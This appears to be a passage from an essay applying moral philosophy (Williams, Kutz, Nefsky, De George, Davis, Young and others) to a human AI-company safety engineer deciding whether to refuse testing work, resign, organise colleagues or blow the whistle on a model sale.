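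Nefsky illustrates this with Kutz's example of a picnic in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. While one friend fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The first friend did nothing wrong, but she may still owe the gardener an apology or a share of the cost, because it was her picnic too. If Kutz is right, the engineer who tests the model for the agency shares responsibility for the sale. Someone who improves the model for every customer takes part in a broader project, and may also bear some responsibility if one of those customers misuses it.

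Nefsky points out that being answerable for a harm is different from having done wrong. A defender of Kutz could reply that the friend had no reason to expect damage to the flowers, whereas someone who joins a harmful project can foresee the harm. Nefsky doubts this is enough, and asks why being one of its authors should make joining wrong if joining makes no difference to the harm.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) develops the criticism for joint projects that do good. Ten thousand people could each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. If one pint is useless to the men, it is hard to see how adding it counts as doing one's part. If it counts because it expresses concern, holding up a banner would do just as well. By the same reasoning, an engineer could wear a protest hoodie to the office and keep testing the model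 instead of refusing to. Nefsky's view is that an act can help bring about a result without deciding it, and that this is the reason to add the pint.

Her objection is more damaging to purely symbolic dissent than to refusing the work itself. George would be doing the research himself, even if someone else could have done it instead. Katz argues similarly that consumers can contribute causally to a wrong even when so many others contribute that it would have happened anyway. This gives the engineer a reason to refuse the test even if refusing wouldn't stop the sale. That reason is weaker the further her work is from the harm, and she has to weigh it against whatever good her testing does.

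### Integrity or self-indulgence

Williams's own objection was about responsibility and integrity. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) describes this as making people answer for what others do. George would have to treat the keener chemist's research as though it were partly his own. He would also have to count his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, and give it up if the others outweighed it. Williams thought that nobody could live like that and still have convictions of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he tried in much of his work to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

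Williams considered the obvious objection that George is being squeamish. On this view, George is protecting his own integrity, which will be no comfort to the victims if the keener chemist produces a deadlier weapon. Williams replied that the charge adds no new fact to the argument, and that someone who makes it is only asking George to look at his feelings from a utilitarian point of view, which is the view in dispute.

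That is a fair answer to a utilitarian, but non-utilitarians can still worry about self-indulgence. Williams returned to the subject in a 1976 essay, where he distinguished caring about what one's act does from caring about oneself as the kind of person who does it. George might refuse because of what nerve gas does to people or because he likes to think of himself as a man who refuses, and no one at the laboratory could tell which from the refusal alone.

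The engineer can test her own motives by asking whether she would still refuse if nobody ever heard about it. If she would, and would also spend her last week writing down the model's known faults for the next tester, she is probably thinking about the people the model might harm. If she would rather the next tester failed so that everyone could see she had been right, she may be acting partly out of vanity. Even then, the work she is refusing may really be wrong.

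### When there is a duty to tell outsiders

An engineer who refuses or resigns takes no part in the sale, but the public still doesn't know about it. The American philosophers Richard De George and Michael Davis disagree about when an employee must also inform the public.

De George set out his conditions in the early 1980s, with engineers particularly in mind. An employee may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious harm, she has reported it to her superior, and she has then tried every other internal channel, up to the board if necessary. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

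Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this theory doesn't fit the whistleblowers the public admires. They usually suffer badly for speaking, they often fail, and sometimes the harm is already done. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer, testified about the Challenger launch after the crew had died, so his testimony could not have saved them. Davis based the duty on complicity instead. An employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she correctly and justifiably believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. That theory required Boisjoly to speak, because his silence would have helped Thiokol give a misleading account of the launch.

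| | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Serious harm that she can help prevent | Her own contribution to serious wrongdoing |
| Internal channels | She must try them all first | Not a separate condition |
| Evidence | Documents that would convince an impartial observer | Justified and true beliefs |
| Chance of success | Good reason to expect change | Not required |

Under De George's conditions, the safety engineer has no duty to go public yet. She hasn't taken the matter to the board, and her list of ten sales proves that logs are missing but not that anyone has been harmed. She may never be able to prove harm, because the agency's network is closed. A company could therefore keep its staff from having a duty to go public by preventing them from finding out what customers do.

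Davis's theory avoids that problem only in part. The engineer doesn't have to expect success, but she must be right that the sale is seriously wrong, and reasonable colleagues disagree with her about that. His theory also gives too little guidance to people who aren't involved, and De George gives a better answer for them. An accountant who comes across proof that a model is killing civilians has no duty under Davis's conditions because she contributed nothing to the killing, although a single email from her might stop it.

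An employee could use both theories. If she has strong evidence and a real chance of preventing serious harm, under De George's conditions she should speak whether or not her own work was involved. If her work is helping to hide a wrong, Davis gives her a reason to speak even if she expects to fail. Neither theory makes a disclosure lawful, and someone who gives classified details to a journalist could go to prison, so she needs legal advice before she contacts a reporter.

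### Changing people or changing the structure

So far the engineer has asked whether her own conduct is acceptable. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this question was often too narrow. In the clothing industry, for example, shoppers, retailers and factory owners can all follow the accepted rules and still sustain a system that exploits the people who sew the clothes. Young used the term "liability model" for the approach courts take, in which they blame particular people and absolve everyone else. She thought this model was right for many purposes, but proposed a "social connection model" alongside it, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). In this model, everyone whose actions help produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change the system, and they can meet it only by acting together.

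Young thought that how much a person should do depends on her power over the process, how much she benefits from it, how strong an interest she has in changing it, and whether she belongs to a group that could act. The engineer has little power over contracts, but she earns a good salary from the company that signs them, and she has colleagues she could organise. A cleaner in the same building has much less reason to risk his job.

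Young wanted people to focus on what they could change in future rather than dwell on guilt. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too lightly. Someone who has a responsibility to act and does nothing year after year must at some point be to blame. The same objection applies to an employee who stays to change the company from inside but never sets a date by which she should have changed something.

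Robin Zheng tried to make the responsibility more specific in *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018). She argued that social structures consist largely of roles, such as teacher, parent or manager, and of what people expect of those who fill them. Each person can therefore press for change by performing her own role differently and pushing at its boundaries. For example, a reviewer might ask every customer for logs, or a lawyer might ask about more than "lawful use". If enough people do this, they change what everybody expects of a reviewer or a lawyer.

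Zheng's proposal gives the engineer something practical to do immediately. Its weakness in a company is that management also defines the roles. The vice-president can tell the reviewer that customers are outside her role, or replace her with someone who already believes that.

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein gave a warning about public policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that also applies here. The i-frame tries to improve individual behaviour within the existing rules, and the s-frame changes the rules. Both had worked on individual remedies, and had come to think that these usually have small effects and draw attention away from taxes, regulation and other systemic measures. Companies that would lose from regulation have encouraged this focus on individuals. BP, for example, helped to popularise the personal carbon footprint. In an earlier experiment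 by Loewenstein and two colleagues, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild nudge towards green energy.

An AI company could do something similar by offering ethics training or letting staff who object move to another team. They would feel better, but the sales would continue. Chater and Loewenstein were criticising measures that leave the rules unchanged, though, so their criticism doesn't apply to an employee who organises her colleagues to demand a new rule.

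Michael Brownstein, Daniel Kelly and Alex Madva had already argued, in *Individualism, Structuralism, and Climate Change* (2021), that we don't have to choose between changing people and changing structures. Rules shape what people do, but people also have to write the rules, vote for them and follow them. A policy that nobody in the launch review believes in is likely to become a formality. On this view, the engineer should choose individual acts for their effect on the structure, so adding a line to the review form would be better than privately deciding to feel bad about the sale.

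They are right that the two depend on each other, but an employee still has to decide how to use her limited time and courage. If she expects managers to push her out in six months, she can't both win over her colleagues one by one and draft a new contract policy. Chater and Loewenstein's warning is useful here because the policy could still be in place after she leaves.

### Questions to answer in order

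The order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. How directly does her work contribute to the harm? George would do the weapons research himself. The safety engineer's test is a step that the sale needs, and a colleague who improves the model for everyone is further away. If she would be carrying out something that she is confident is gravely wrong, she should refuse that task, even if someone else will do it. In less clear cases she needs the other questions too.

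2. How soon would somebody else do the work, and how well? She should look for evidence and not take her employer's word for it. She can find out how long the last vacancy on her team stayed open, who else has run the test, and whether the vice-president can waive it. A careless replacement is a reason to stay, and so is no replacement at all if the sale would go ahead untested.

3. What could she change by staying, and by what date should it show? Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the vice-president is open to persuasion, and that if he is, he has a 40 per cent chance of giving way in any quarter. That makes a 20 per cent chance of success in the first quarter. If he hasn't moved after three quarters, the chance that he was ever persuadable has fallen to about 18 per cent, and her chance of success in the next quarter is 7 per cent. She should write down now what she would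 count as progress, such as a question about logs on the review form by the end of March, because by March she will have new reasons to wait.

4. Who bears the cost? George's wife and children would pay for his refusal, and the engineer may have dependants of her own. She should work out how many months she could live without a salary and what equity she would lose. She should also consider colleagues who might follow her, especially those whose visas depend on their jobs, and the people whom an untested model could harm. An employee who can't afford to resign may still be able to refuse one task, or to keep a dated record for someone who can act on it.

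5. Can she join leaving to disclosure or organising? A quiet resignation tells managers little and takes an objector out of the next review. Before she gives notice, she can ask a colleague to take over the question about logs, find out which laws protect a report, and read what her contract says about criticism. If she means to give her reasons publicly, as Alex Turner did after leaving DeepMind, she should ask whether managers could still act on them. A resignation the week before the agency's contract comes up for renewal gives them a decision to reconsider, while one the week after may have to wait until the next renewal.
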